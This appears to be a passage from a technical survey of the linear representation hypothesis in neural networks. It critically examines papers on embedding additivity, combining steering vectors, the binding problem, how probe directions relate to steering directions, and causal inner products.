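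Guo and colleagues conclude that additivity emerges during training and grows through SBERT's layers before dropping at the last one. The baselines make both conclusions doubtful. Untrained BERT already finds the right combination 44 per cent of the time, and two million training steps raise this only to 48. In SBERT, the true cosine falls at the last layer, but the shuffled one falls further, so the gap between them is widest there. The score is already 59 per cent before the first layer, where the embedding is little more than an average of word vectors and so is nearly additive in the words by construction. Much of what the test detects could therefore come from sentences about the same concepts using the same words.

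Shared wording cannot help predictions in a knowledge graph, which is a network of facts that link people and things. Guo and colleagues took embeddings of 6,040 users that a model had learned from their film ratings, and averaged them for each of 14 combinations of gender and age group. When they left out one combination and predicted its average, the predictions had a cosine of 0.97 with the truth and nearly always identified the right group. However, the model was trained to score facts by adding vectors, which favours this result. They also tried to predict vectors from word2vec, an older set of word vectors, for words such as "weightily" using vectors for their roots and suffixes. The cosine was only 0.44, and the squared error was 39.9, not far below 43.9, the lowest error with shuffled labels.

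Compound words pose a similar problem, because their meanings range from transparent ("bookstore") to opaque ("hotdog"). *How do Transformer Embeddings Represent Compositions?* (Nagar, Rawal and colleagues, 2025) compared the embeddings of 8,956 compounds with the sums of their parts' embeddings. The average cosine was 0.85 for embedding models from Google and Mistral, 0.61 for one from OpenAI, and 0.89 for BERT. BERT's figure is the weakest evidence for addition, because pairs of unrelated compounds had similar cosines in that model. In the other three models, the cosines for unrelated pairs hardly overlapped with those between compounds and their sums.

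In the Mistral model, invented compounds such as "zoodough" fitted the sum as well as real ones did, with an average cosine of 0.86 compared with 0.85. Nagar and colleagues infer that additivity comes from the architecture rather than the training data, but the model might instead have learned during training to fall back on the parts of an unfamiliar word. The close match for real compounds is also ambiguous, since an embedding of "hamstring" that resembled "ham" plus "string" would reflect the word's spelling better than its meaning.

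In a harder comparison using phrases, "red" plus "ball" was closer to "red ball" in the Google and Mistral models than either word alone or the paraphrase "ball is red-colored" was. Only "red-colored ball" was closer. These sums use the vectors of the individual words, which may not be the best vectors for an additive fit. For CLIP's adjective and object captions, averaging the single-word embeddings gave an error of 0.43, compared with 0.23 for vectors that Trager and colleagues computed from the combinations themselves.

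### Adding steering vectors

An experimenter who adds two steering vectors at the same layer gets h + v₁ + v₂, which is a sum by construction. The experiment can therefore say nothing about whether the network's own activations are additive. It tests whether the effects on the output are. If s measures some property of the output, effects add when

s(h + v₁ + v₂) − s(h + v₁) − s(h + v₂) + s(h) = 0

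The effects of two vectors on the log-odds of two tokens always add at the last layer. At earlier layers, smoothness guarantees only that they add approximately when steering is weak. Whether effects add also depends on the scale of s. If two vectors each raise a probability from 0.5 to 0.88, their gains cannot add, because the total would exceed 1, even if their effects on the log-odds do add. A rating out of 100 is capped in the same way.

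Experiments that combine vectors have had mixed success. In *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026) combined vectors for writing styles in Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, and had another language model rate the results from 0 to 100. With two vectors, the average style score was 16 to 40 points lower than with one, depending on the model and the method of combining them. Scores fell further with a third and fourth vector.

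Part of the loss occurs because some of the methods average the vectors, which weakens the effect of each. The methods that kept each vector's strength lost 16 to 29 points, and their coherence ratings were only 37 to 56. Subbiah and colleagues had tuned each vector separately to give the strongest style that kept coherence at 75 or above. The sum of two perpendicular vectors of equal length is about 1.4 times as long as either, so adding them can push the activation too far even if the styles do not interfere. Lengthening a single vector by the same factor would be a good control.

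*Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering* (Kang, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) found that adding vectors works when they are nearly orthogonal and each is added at the layer that suits it best.

*ORBIT* (Ghasemi, Ziashahabi and colleagues, 2026) describes two geometric reasons why sums of trait vectors go wrong. The first is that the vectors differ in length. In Llama 3.2 3B, the longest was up to 2.8 times as long as the shortest, so it dominated the sum. The second is that the vectors overlap. At layer 14 of the same model, the cosine was −0.45 between the vectors for a concise and an expert tone, and 0.46 between those for a casual and an empathetic tone.

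If two vectors have length 1 and a cosine of c, their sum has a projection of 1 + c onto each. Adding "concise" to "expert" leaves 55 per cent of the intended push along either direction, while "casual" and "empathetic" each get 146 per cent. This interference isn't evidence against additivity, because it would also occur in a perfectly additive model. It might not weaken the traits either, since a probe for one trait can be unaffected by the other trait's vector even when the two vectors overlap.

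*Stable and Explainable Personality Trait Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) gives a theorem about the sum v₁ + λv₂, where the first trait's strength is fixed and the second's is adjustable. Under its assumptions, some λ produces both traits if the cosine c between the vectors is zero or positive, but if c is negative, at least one trait fails for every λ. This is because, in the calculation above, a negative c keeps the push along the first vector, 1 + λc, below 1 for any positive λ, while the push along the second, λ + c, reaches 1 only if λ is greater than 1. In this simple geometry, strengthening both vectors solves the problem. With c = −0.45, multiplying each by 1.82 restores the full push in both directions, though the sum is then longer than either original vector and may make the text less coherent.

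To separate overlap between two vectors from a true interaction, an experimenter has to measure how each vector alone changes both traits, add those changes on a scale without a ceiling, and check whether the effect of the combined vectors differs from that sum. Comparing a trait's score under one vector with its score under both cannot separate the two.

### Which object has which property?

A more fundamental objection, known as the binding problem, is that a plain sum cannot record how its parts relate to each other. Wattenberg and Viégas (2024), in *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*, give the example of a duck perched on a capybara. Adding a duck vector to a capybara vector gives the same result as it would for a capybara perched on a duck. Likewise, a red square beside a blue circle gives the same sum as a blue square beside a red circle. No probe, however complex, can tell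 the scenes in either pair apart, because their activations are identical.

Most of the tests above could not have detected it, because their grids describe a single object or a list of concepts. Uselis and colleagues acknowledge that such lists leave out how attributes bind to objects.

One reply is to give each role its own matrix. If x is the vector for the animal on top and y the vector for the animal underneath, the scene becomes

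r = Ax + By

Let duck be (1, 0) and capybara (0, 1). Suppose the matrix A puts the top animal's vector into the first two of four entries, and B puts the bottom animal's vector into the last two. Adding the results gives (1, 0, 0, 1) for a duck on a capybara and (0, 1, 1, 0) for a capybara on a duck. The roles do not need separate entries. If A and B are random rotations of a space with thousands of dimensions, Ax and By are nearly perpendicular, so a dot product with A times the duck vector still shows whether the duck is on top. However, the same space then holds twice as many vectors, so they interfere with each other more. Applying the matrices repeatedly can represent nested structures, such as the parts of a sentence.

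With this approach, an activation is still a weighted sum of vectors, as Elhage and colleagues' definition requires, and the grid of upper animals against lower animals is perfectly additive. But "duck" now has a separate direction for each role, and a steering vector for ducks on top might do nothing to ducks underneath. Wattenberg and Viégas call such duplicates echo features and warn that methods for finding features would list them as if they were unrelated.

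The reply also risks making the hypothesis trivial. If "duck on top" counts as a feature, "duck on top of a capybara" could count as one too, and a network with a separate vector for every possible scene would then qualify as linear. The role matrices make the hypothesis more than trivial because the same A and B must work for every animal. With 100 animals, they produce 200 vectors, compared with 9,900 if every ordered pair of different animals had its own. They can also be tested, because a linear map fitted on some animals to turn "on top" vectors into "underneath" vectors should also work for animals left out of the fitting.

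Other replies weaken the original claim further. A network could store products of features, with entries that are active only when "red" and "square" belong to the same object. These products are interaction terms, so the representation is not additive in colour and shape. A transformer can also spread the information over several tokens. It might add the same arbitrary ID vector to the activations for an object and its property, so that later layers can match them. Each activation could still be a sum, but the ID vector has no meaning by itself, and you can only tell which property belongs to which object by comparing tokens.

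Wattenberg and Viégas present role matrices as a possibility and leave open whether real networks use them. The idea is plausible because attention, the part of a transformer that moves information between tokens, multiplies that information by a matrix before adding it to the residual stream. However, each of these matrices can carry only part of an activation, and the outputs of different matrices may overlap.

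## Do the direction that reads a concept and the direction that changes it agree?

Concepts can add up perfectly in a part of the activation that the rest of the network does not use. Suppose a network stores a number x in two entries, so that every activation is (x, x), but its later layers use only the second entry. A probe on the first entry reads x without error, but changing that entry does not affect the output. Tests based only on activations would not reveal that the first entry is merely correlated with what the network uses, because it varies along a straight line and encodes x the same way in every context.

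If the direction that best reveals a concept is also the one that best changes it, the probe has probably found something the network uses. Researchers often measure this agreement with the cosine between the two directions, and often find that it is close to zero. *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment* (2026) compares probes for the human values that a text emphasises with steering directions for the same values in Llama 3.1 8B. All 12 cosines were between 0.01 and 0.09, although steering along directions computed from contrasts did change which values the model emphasised. Cosines this low don't refute linear encoding, because a perfectly linear network can also produce them.

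### The best probe in a perfectly linear network

Take a concept that is either absent (x = 0) or present (x = 1), and let

h = h₀ + x·m + noise

where m is the mean difference and the noise is everything else that varies between inputs. The covariance matrix of the noise, Σ, has the variance of each entry on its diagonal. Its other cells describe how strongly each pair of entries varies together. Σ is called the within-class covariance because it describes the spread among inputs with the same label.

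A probe w gives the two classes average scores that differ by w·m, while the scores within each class have variance wᵀΣw. The probe that makes the gap largest relative to the spread is

w = Σ⁻¹m

or any positive multiple of it. If the noise is normally distributed, no other score separates the classes better, linear or not. This probe points along m only in special cases, for example when the noise is equally strong in every direction.

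For example, let m = (0.1, 1), with uncorrelated noise of variance 0.01 in the first entry and 1 in the second. The concept shifts each entry by exactly one standard deviation, so the two entries are equally informative. To give them equal influence, the probe has to magnify the first:

w = (0.1/0.01, 1/1) = (10, 1)

cosine = (10 × 0.1 + 1 × 1) / (10.05 × 1.005) ≈ 0.2

The angle is 79 degrees, even though the encoding is exactly linear. The probe ranks a random activation with the concept above a random one without it 84 per cent of the time. The mean difference, used as a probe, does so only 76 per cent of the time. If the first entry and its noise were both ten times smaller, the best probe would be just as accurate, but the cosine would fall to 0.02, which is typical of two random directions in 2,304 dimensions.

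Correlated noise can even give weight to entries that contain no information about the concept, such as the language entry in the miniature model of film reviews. *Learning how to explain neural networks* (2017) explains more generally that when data contain a signal and a distractor, the weights have to be perpendicular to the distractor, so the distractor largely determines their direction. The problem is familiar from brain imaging. *Interpreting Encoding and Decoding Models* (2018) describes decoders that give large weights to uninformative locations because these help to cancel noise elsewhere.

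To get from the probe back to the mean difference, one multiplies by the covariance. Since w = Σ⁻¹m, it follows that Σw = m. The covariance of all the activations, with both classes mixed together, is Σ_h = Σ + π(1 − π)mmᵀ, where π is the share of inputs with the concept. Therefore

Σ_h w = [1 + π(1 − π)(m·w)] m

which is again a multiple of m. In the example with π = ½, Σ_h w is (0.15, 1.5), or 1.5 times m. Each entry of Σ_h w is the covariance between that entry of the activation and the probe's score, so the vector describes how activations typically move as the score rises. Haufe and others proposed this correction for brain recordings in 2014. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) notes that, for the probe Σ⁻¹m, it completely removes the influence of entries that only cancel noise.

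However, this relation cannot test for linear encoding, because it holds algebraically for any two groups of activations, including two sections of an arc. So neither a low cosine is evidence against linear encoding, nor is recovering m from the probe evidence for it.

### What a probe should be able to predict

A better test is whether a probe predicts what interventions do. Fit w and b on one set of inputs so that w·h + b matches an output score s, such as the log-odds of two words. Then take different inputs, add a vector δ about as long as the differences between real activations, and check whether

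s(h + δ) − s(h) ≈ w·δ

Smoothness guarantees such a prediction only when δ is small and w is the gradient at that h. This test fixes w in advance and uses a large δ. The curved toy model fails it because the output changes less than the probe predicts.

Two versions of the test are too easy to pass. If the experimenter reapplies the probe at the edited layer, its score necessarily changes by w·δ. If the experimenter edits the last layer, where log-odds are exactly linear, a well-fitted probe can succeed in any language model. The edit therefore needs to come several layers before the output.

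Whether a probe correctly predicts the effect of adding δ also depends on the choice of δ. In the network that stores x twice, a probe on the first entry predicts that adding (1, 0) will raise the output by 1, and a probe that averages the two entries predicts ½. The true effect is 0. But both probes correctly predict that adding (1, 1) will raise the output by 1. Since every natural activation has the form (x, x), observing activations alone cannot reveal which entry the later layers use.

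Guo, Li and Chen (2026) prove a general version of this in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* We can infer nothing about the size or sign of an edit's average effect from natural activations and the outputs they produce, unless the average edit is a combination of differences between those activations. The mean difference is always such a combination, so it is a fairer test of linear encoding than the probe's direction, which may move the activation to a value that no input produces.

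### From the best probe to the mean difference

Most studies compare a single probe with a single steering vector. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested a whole series of directions between the two:

w_λ ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹m

Here I is the identity matrix. The covariance has its full effect when λ is small, and the direction turns towards m as λ grows. λ had to be positive because there were fewer examples than entries in h, so Σ has no inverse. λ was measured in units of τ, the average within-class variance per entry.

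The experiments used Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 3.5 9B and Gemma 3 12B, at a layer a little under halfway through each model. The two main concepts were truthfulness and sentiment. The data for truthfulness were true and false answers to 817 questions, and the data for sentiment were 2,000 Yelp reviews. Half of the data was used to compute the directions and the other half to test them. For truthfulness, the steering effect was the change in the log-probability gap between the true answer and the most likely false one. For sentiment, it was the change in the log-odds of positive versus negative words.

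A stronger push along a direction usually has a larger effect, which would make the comparison unfair. Sadeghi and Becker therefore set the strength for each direction so that they all changed the model's predictions on 200 neutral sentences by the same small amount.

In all six combinations of model and concept, the best direction for reading differed from the best direction for steering. Reading worked best near λ = τ, where the probe ranked an example with the concept above one without it 96 to 98 per cent of the time, compared with 60 to 89 per cent for the mean difference. Steering worked best with λ between 10τ and 316τ, where the direction is much closer to the mean difference. For truthfulness, steering with the direction at τ had 21 to 64 per cent of the effect of steering with the mean difference.

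The sentiment results were less clear at first. The best probe steered about as well as the mean difference, and an intermediate direction had 27 to 56 per cent more effect than the mean difference. But the probe had used up to 120 words of each review, while the steering prompts contained only the first 24 words and a short closing phrase. When both used the same text, the intermediate direction's advantage disappeared in Llama and Gemma and shrank in Qwen. The effect of the direction at τ fell to between 22 and 54 per cent of the mean difference's. The best directions for reading and steering still differed in every case.

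Sadeghi and Becker then repeated the comparison at ten depths in each model, and the separation held in 59 of 60 settings. The exception was truthfulness at layer 4 of Llama, where the mean difference did not steer the model in the intended direction. The separation is less clear for a third concept, whether the model can reach a correct answer to a factual question. Steering towards "unknown" made the models abstain on 18 to 44 per cent more of the questions where their wrong answers were unstable. In Qwen and Gemma, the probe had about the same effect as the mean difference.

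Covariance explains why the two directions differ, but not why the mean difference steers better. If later layers read the concept with the best probe, a push along that probe would have the largest effect for its length. Sadeghi and Becker instead tried assuming that only a push's component along m matters. A direction's effect relative to that of m should then be its cosine with m, multiplied by how much larger a push along it can be than one along m for the same disturbance. The table compares this prediction with the measured effect.

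| Concept | Model | Near the best probe (τ): predicted / measured | Near the mean difference (100τ): predicted / measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | Llama | 0.38 / 0.21 | 0.96 / 1.00 |
| Truthfulness | Qwen | 0.33 / 0.25 | 1.11 / 1.12 |
| Truthfulness | Gemma | 0.33 / 0.64 | 0.58 / 1.03 |
| Sentiment | Llama | 0.59 / 0.76 | 1.12 / 1.29 |
| Sentiment | Qwen | 0.63 / 0.79 | 1.19 / 1.51 |
| Sentiment | Gemma | 0.57 / 1.00 | 0.86 / 1.16 |

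Across all 14 directions, predicted and measured effects correlated at 0.91 to 1.00. The predictions were too low for Gemma, whose mean difference has a large component that helps with neither reading nor steering. For sentiment in Llama and Qwen, part of the push perpendicular to m also had an effect. The geometry therefore mostly explains why the best probe has a weak effect, without assuming a nonlinear encoding.

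But the comparison used small pushes. The push along the mean difference was 10 per cent of the activation's length in Llama and Qwen and 1 per cent in Gemma. Smoothness makes the effects of small enough pushes approximately linear, so these results are better evidence of which directions the later layers respond to than of how large a push can be before the response stops being linear.

Probes also transferred between models better than steering vectors did. Sadeghi and Becker fitted linear maps between the models' activations on 12,800 neutral texts. They transferred the steering vectors, which were mean differences, using the map from the source model to the target model. A probe scores activations rather than moving them, so they transferred it using the transpose of the map from target to source. Across 12 combinations of model pair and concept, transferred probes kept 81 to 91 per cent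 of the target probe's above-chance performance, while transferred steering vectors kept 44 to 93 per cent of the target's steering effect. The probe kept the larger share in 11 of the 12.

The two percentages are not directly comparable, because the probes' scores were near the maximum. On a scale without a maximum, probes did better in nine cases. The maps also fitted the concept texts less well than the neutral texts, which may explain some of the lost steering effect. Nine of the 12 comparisons were inconclusive by the thresholds Sadeghi and Becker set in advance.

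The mean difference also steers better in a much larger model. *Controlling Tool Use with Heading-Specific Activation Steering* (2026) reports that, in Llama 3.1 70B, the mean difference suppressed tool use far more strongly than a linear probe's direction did.

### Perfect detectors at nearly right angles

Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) present low cosines between the two directions in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* as evidence that models use largely separate computations to detect a concept and to act on it. They asked Gemma 2 2B 50 questions about invented things, such as the capital of Norlandia, and 50 about real ones. The activations separated the two sets perfectly from layer 5 onwards, but the model still made up answers to about 70 per cent of the questions about invented things.

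The first detector used the mean difference. The second used the average output vector of cautious opening words such as "Unfortunately" minus that of confident ones such as "Paris". Both detectors were perfect or nearly so. The direction for changing the behaviour was built in the same way as the second detector, but from words that begin refusals and words that begin compliant answers. Its cosine was −0.06 with the first detector and 0.12 with the second. The cosine between the two detectors was only 0.11.

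The word-based cosine was between 0.12 and 0.20 in four models, and Galeone and colleagues take this consistency as a sign of a general pattern. But the word lists overlap. "I" is on the positive side of both directions, "The" is on the negative side of both, and "It" is on opposite sides. If all the output vectors were perpendicular and equally long, this overlap alone would give a cosine of 0.11. The choice of words could therefore account for much of the agreement between models.

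The directions also represent different concepts. One distinguishes unfamiliar names from familiar ones, and the other makes the model decline to answer. A model can represent a name as unfamiliar and still output a guess, so moving activations along the detector direction need not cause refusals. Adding the mean difference actually made refusals less common. The small cosine between the two detectors is also unsurprising, because with 100 questions and 2,304 entries, many quite different directions can separate the two sets.

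Galeone and colleagues provide the best evidence against using the cosine as a test. They found a word-based direction that both detected and controlled whether the model wrapped its answers in code formatting. A direction computed from activations for the same behaviour was nearly perpendicular to the one that worked. They conclude that the angle does not predict steerability, since low cosines occur even for behaviour that is easy to steer.

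They also rotated the word-based detector by 15 degrees towards the refusal direction. On questions with subtly false premises, steering with the rotated detector raised refusals to 60 per cent, from 13 per cent with no steering. This doesn't show that the rotation helped, because the comparison wasn't with the unrotated detector. In a pilot with 20 easier questions, the unrotated detector produced 17 refusals and the rotated one 18.

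A similar confusion between concepts may explain some failures to steer models towards correct answers. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) describes seven ways of choosing a direction for answer correctness, including probe weights, a mean difference and directions trained for the purpose. Steering along these directions did not consistently change how often the model succeeded on new questions. The evaluations were small, but a null result is plausible even if a probe can predict success, because a model's activations may indicate that it is likely to be wrong when it doesn't have the right answer available.

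Accuracy on new examples might be a better guide than the angle. Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing*, studied models that abandon a correct answer when the user objects. They computed the difference in mean activations between cases where the model gave in and cases where it held firm, then removed that direction from every layer. Removing it cut the rate of switching to a wrong answer by 4.8 percentage points in Qwen 2.5 7B, where the direction scored 0.778 on held-out questions (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). It had no detectable effect in Llama 3.1 8B, where the direction scored 0.710, or in Qwen 2.5 1.5B, where the direction had failed their validation test.

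Aamir and Bin Adil conclude that probe quality predicts causal relevance, but three models are too few to establish this. The estimated reduction for the smallest model was 2.1 points, with a confidence interval from a 5.9-point reduction to a 2.1-point increase. This overlaps widely with the interval for Qwen 7B, a reduction of 1.2 to 8.3 points.

### Weight on directions that the network ignores

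Some probes really do read from directions that the network doesn't use. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, trace this to how researchers fit them. Ordinary least squares chooses the weights that minimise the squared prediction error. Ridge regression adds a penalty, λ times the sum of the squared weights. If the activations are expressed in principal components, which are perpendicular directions with uncorrelated coordinates, the weight on each component is

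weight = covariance with the target / (variance + λ/n)

where n is the number of examples. Ordinary least squares is the case λ = 0.

Even when a component is unrelated to the target, their covariance in a finite sample typically differs from zero by about σ_v σ_f/√n, where σ_v and σ_f are the standard deviations of the component and the target. Dividing by the component's variance, σ_v², gives a typical weight of σ_f/(σ_v√n), which grows without limit as σ_v approaches zero. With 8,000 examples and σ_f = 1, a component with a standard deviation of 1 gets a weight of about 0.01, while one with a standard deviation of 0.01 gets about 1.1. A ridge penalty of λ = 10,000 reduces the second weight to about 0.0001.

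As λ grows very large, the weights become proportional to the covariances. For a concept that is either present or absent, the probe then points along the mean difference. Ridge regression thus produces a series of directions much like Sadeghi and Becker's.

Emneby and colleagues tested this on two networks. One was a small transformer that predicts symbols from a process with three hidden states, so the correct prediction is known exactly. The other was Llama 2 7B, where they used a probe at layer 8 to read the birth years of 8,000 people. To intervene on a birth year, they replaced one person's coordinate along the probe's direction with another person's. This should have moved the model's predicted decade to the second person's. For comparison, they also trained a direction to make these swaps work, without regard to how well it read the year.

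| Network | Measure | Ordinary probe | Ridge probe | Intervention-trained direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | Reading error | 0.067 | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| Llama 2 7B | Intervention error | 13.7 | 7.1 | 6.4 |
| Llama 2 7B | Angle to the trained direction | 85° | 26° | 0° |
| Small transformer | Reading error | 0.0001 | 0.0040 | 0.0032 |
| Small transformer | Intervention error | 0.214 | 0.0020 | 0.0019 |
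| Small transformer | Angle to the trained direction | 90° | 29° | 0° |

The ordinary probes read the concept most accurately, but using them to intervene changed almost nothing. In Llama, their intervention error was the same as with no intervention. Testing the Llama probe on new people would have revealed part of the problem, because its reading error rose from 0.05 to 0.38. A similar test would not have helped in the small transformer, where the ordinary probe still read new sequences about ten times more accurately than the ridge probe. About 92 per cent of the ordinary probe's squared weight lay on one direction with a variance of 10⁻¹⁸, which is so small that it may be rounding error.

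These failures come from the fitting method, since both networks also had directions that worked much better. The ridge probes are partial evidence for linear encoding, because Emneby and colleagues fitted each one only to read the target and used interventions only to choose λ. In Llama, the swaps were also of natural size. But the ridge probe reduced the typical error only from 3.7 decades to 2.7, and the intervention-trained direction reduced it only to 2.5. A single direction at this layer therefore controls only part of the model's prediction. The near-perfect result for the small transformer is less informative, because the edits came just before the output layer, where log-odds are linear anyway.

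### Reading at one layer and steering at another

Even a good direction can fail if a researcher adds it at the wrong layer. In Sadeghi and Becker's measurements on Llama, the best truthfulness probe scored almost the same at layer 10 (0.946) and layer 28 (0.937), but adding the mean difference increased the margin for the true answer by 0.455 at layer 10 and only 0.011 at layer 28. Sentiment showed the opposite trend, with larger effects at layer 28 than in the middle of the network, so a researcher could not have used probe scores to choose where to steer either concept.

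Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, suggests using the logit lens to predict where steering will work. The logit lens applies the model's output matrix to an activation from an earlier layer to get a next-word prediction. Across 24 concepts, each with two classes of answers, the highest accuracy of these predictions had a rank correlation of 0.86 to 0.91 with the largest steering effect in five models. At layer 15 of Gemma 2 2B, a small trained network could recover most answers to five kinds of question, but the logit lens recovered none. Adding the mean difference had no effect at that layer and worked only in later ones.

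Billa's conclusion that the middle layers encode these answers nonlinearly doesn't follow, because the logit lens is only one of many possible linear readouts, and the answer may lie along directions that later layers have yet to convert into output. A successful push near the end of the network is also weak evidence of linear encoding, since little computation remains before the output.

Later layers can also undo a push. *Stories in Space* (2026) tracked a push along probe weights by applying further probes at later layers. The effect appeared where it was supposed to, then faded within a few layers and left the model's behaviour unchanged. With pushes at a range of layers, the effect lasted to the output. Such self-correction is evidence about the later computation, but does not show that the original encoding was curved.

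### When the predicted effect does not appear

Guo, Li and Chen measured how badly single-feature probes can mispredict the effect of changing a feature, using sparse autoencoder features from GPT-2, two sizes of Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 8B. For each feature, they regressed the log-probability of the right answer on the activation's score along that feature's direction, then compared the slope with the effect of a small push along the same direction. The median effect was 3 to 5 per cent of the effect predicted from the slope.

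The gap has two main sources. The response is curved across prompts, so the slope of a straight fit differs from the model's average sensitivity to small changes. Each regression also left out every other feature, so a feature's estimated effect included the effects of anything that varied with it. The error from curvature was typically larger in all four models, though each regression used at most 11 prompts. The probes also read only the last token. In GPT-2 and the Gemma models, about a third of the features affected the answer from earlier tokens and had essentially no predicted effect. This helps explain why the probes predicted the direction of change correctly in only 17 to 35 per cent of cases when Guo, Li and Chen removed a feature.

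Gradients did much better, giving the correct direction in 91 to 97 per cent of cases, but we would expect this for small changes to a smooth function. The average gradient also gave the right sign for nearly all pushes as large as a feature's highest observed activation. At five times that size, it was off by more than half for most features. The response is therefore also nonlinear for pushes larger than natural inputs produce.

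Jeong, Choi and colleagues (2026) ran a stronger test in robotics. In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis for Vision-Language-Action Models*, they studied a model that turns camera images and an instruction into robot arm movements. In a simulated task with two mugs, they fitted probes to predict how a planned sequence of eight actions would change quantities such as a mug's height. On new episodes, the probes explained 90 to 98 per cent of the variance in how the mugs' positions changed.

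To turn a probe into a steering direction, Jeong and colleagues combined it with the Jacobian of the part of the model that converts activations into actions. Pushes along this direction steadily increased the intended quantity in 138 of 140 held-out cases. The strongest pushes forward and backward along it typically produced results about a centimetre apart. Pushing along the raw probe direction was much less effective; for example, it changed the height of the arm by 0.4 millimetres instead of 9.8.

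A probe for the arm's current height did worse still, moving the arm 4.2 millimetres the wrong way. The height may still be linearly encoded. If the model's estimate of the arm's height is too high, lowering the arm is a sensible response, so even with a perfect linear encoding, the direction that reads the height need not be one that raises the arm.

The experiment meets part of the criterion, because probes fitted on some episodes predicted, over a finite range, which pushes would work in others. But Jeong and colleagues computed a new direction for every state, so the result is not evidence that a single direction works everywhere. The Jacobian supplied much of the information about how to change the action, and smoothness guarantees that such a local direction exists.

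Mismatches count against linear encoding when these other explanations have been ruled out. To rule them out, the probe should be regularised and measure the concept that the push is meant to change. The push should be of natural size, along the mean difference, and at a layer where steering works. If its effect still varies unpredictably between inputs, a fixed linear readout is a poor description of how the network uses the concept. The strongest candidates for such a mismatch are the mean differences that Shafran and Geva tested, some of which suppressed the intended concept in unfavourable contexts, and the truth direction whose effect changed during a conversation. Covariance alone cannot explain either result, because the vector stayed the same while its effect changed.

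## Which inner product and which changes of coordinates

The angle between a probe and a steering vector depends on the coordinates in which a network happens to store its activations. Suppose we multiply every activation h by an invertible matrix A, and multiply the weights that read from h by A⁻¹ to compensate. The network's output stays the same. A steering vector is a difference between activations, so it changes along with them. A probe has to undo the change to keep its readings:

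v becomes Av, and w becomes (A⁻¹)ᵀw

The dot product w·v is the amount by which adding v to an activation changes the reading of the probe w. An invertible linear change of coordinates A turns v into Av and wᵀ into wᵀA⁻¹, so the dot product stays the same, because wᵀA⁻¹Av = w·v. Adding a constant vector to every activation does not change v and changes only the probe's constant term.

This example needs only the first two entries of the miniature model of film reviews. The table shows the model's praise step, French step and sentiment probe in the original coordinates and after two changes of coordinates.

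| | Original (x, y) | (x − y, y) | (x + 3y, y) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Praise step | (2, 0) | (2, 0) | (2, 0) |
| French step | (1, 1) | (0, 1) | (4, 1) |
| Sentiment probe | (½, −½) | (½, 0) | (½, −2) |
| Probe's response to praise | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Probe's response to French | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Angle between the two steps | 45° | 90° | 14° |
| Angle between probe and praise step | 45° | 0° | 76° |

The probe works equally well in all three columns, but the angles differ widely. Since w·v stays fixed, the cosine between a probe and a steering vector can't change sign. If the cosine is positive, a suitable A can give it any value greater than 0 and at most 1. Yao and colleagues prove that no rule, except the one that always returns zero, can convert probes into steering vectors consistently in every coordinate system, so a conversion requires an inner product.

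### What needs an inner product

An inner product assigns the number aᵀMb to two vectors a and b, where M is a symmetric matrix for which the squared length aᵀMa is positive whenever a is nonzero. The ordinary dot product has M = I. For each of the five criteria, the table separates the claims that hold in every linear coordinate system from those that depend on M.

| Criterion | Needs no inner product | Needs an inner product |
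|---|---|---|
| 1. One direction across contexts | Differences are exactly parallel; a probe from one context works in another | Average cosine between differences |
| 2. Straightness | The path lies on a line | Distance between path and line; angle between tangents |
| 3. Additivity | The interaction term is zero | Length of the interaction term; R² over all entries |
| 4. Reading and changing agree | The probe predicts the effect of adding v | Cosine between w and v; comparisons of pushes of equal length |
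| 5. Claims about angles | None | All |

The claims in the middle column are central to the linear representation hypothesis. Real activations never satisfy them exactly, and most measures of how close they come are in the right-hand column. One solution is to measure a failure by its effect. For example, the dot product of the interaction term with a sentiment probe gives the error in sentiment, and it is the same in all coordinates.

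Another way is to compute M from the network itself. If S is the covariance matrix of some set of vectors, multiplying those vectors by A turns S into ASAᵀ, and

(Av)ᵀ(ASAᵀ)⁻¹(Av) = vᵀS⁻¹v

Lengths and angles based on S⁻¹ therefore stay the same under any invertible linear change of coordinates. But a network contains many sets of vectors, each with its own covariance, so this property alone is not a reason to prefer one covariance over another.

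### The causal inner product

Park and colleagues derive an inner product from the effect steering should have. They work at the last layer, where the log-odds of two tokens are linear in h. The difference between the output vectors of "queen" and "king" is therefore a probe, and they aim to find the corresponding steering vector.

Two concepts are causally separable if each can vary freely while the other stays fixed. Gender and the switch from English to French are separable, because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations. The switches from English to French and from English to Russian are not separable, because an English word cannot be switched to both languages at once.

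Let u_W be the direction that token differences for concept W share. A steering vector v_W should raise W and leave every separable concept Z alone:

v_W·u_W > 0 and v_W·u_Z = 0

If activations have d entries, and W and d − 1 separable concepts give d independent directions, these conditions determine v_W up to its length. In the miniature model, the sentiment probe is (½, −½) and the French probe is (0, 1). The praise step must have a zero dot product with (0, 1), so it points along (2, 0). The French step must have a zero dot product with (½, −½), so it points along (1, 1).

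A causal inner product does this for all concepts at once. It is any M for which u_WᵀMu_Z = 0 whenever W and Z are separable. The vector v_W = Mu_W then meets both conditions. In the miniature model, the matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 1) maps the two probes to (½, 0) and (1, 1), which are the right directions.

Finding M directly would require the directions of thousands of concepts. Park and colleagues instead make an assumption about the vocabulary: learning that a randomly chosen token is French says almost nothing about whether it is masculine or feminine. So v_W·u and v_Z·u should be uncorrelated across tokens. If C is the covariance matrix of the output vectors, this means v_WᵀCv_Z = 0. Substituting v = Mu gives u_WᵀMCMu_Z = 0, and with M = C⁻¹ this becomes u_WᵀC⁻¹u_Z = 0, which is the condition for a causal inner product. The steering vector is then

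v_W = C⁻¹u_W

The formula resembles the covariance relation between a probe and a mean difference, but it uses the spread of output vectors, not the spread of activations.

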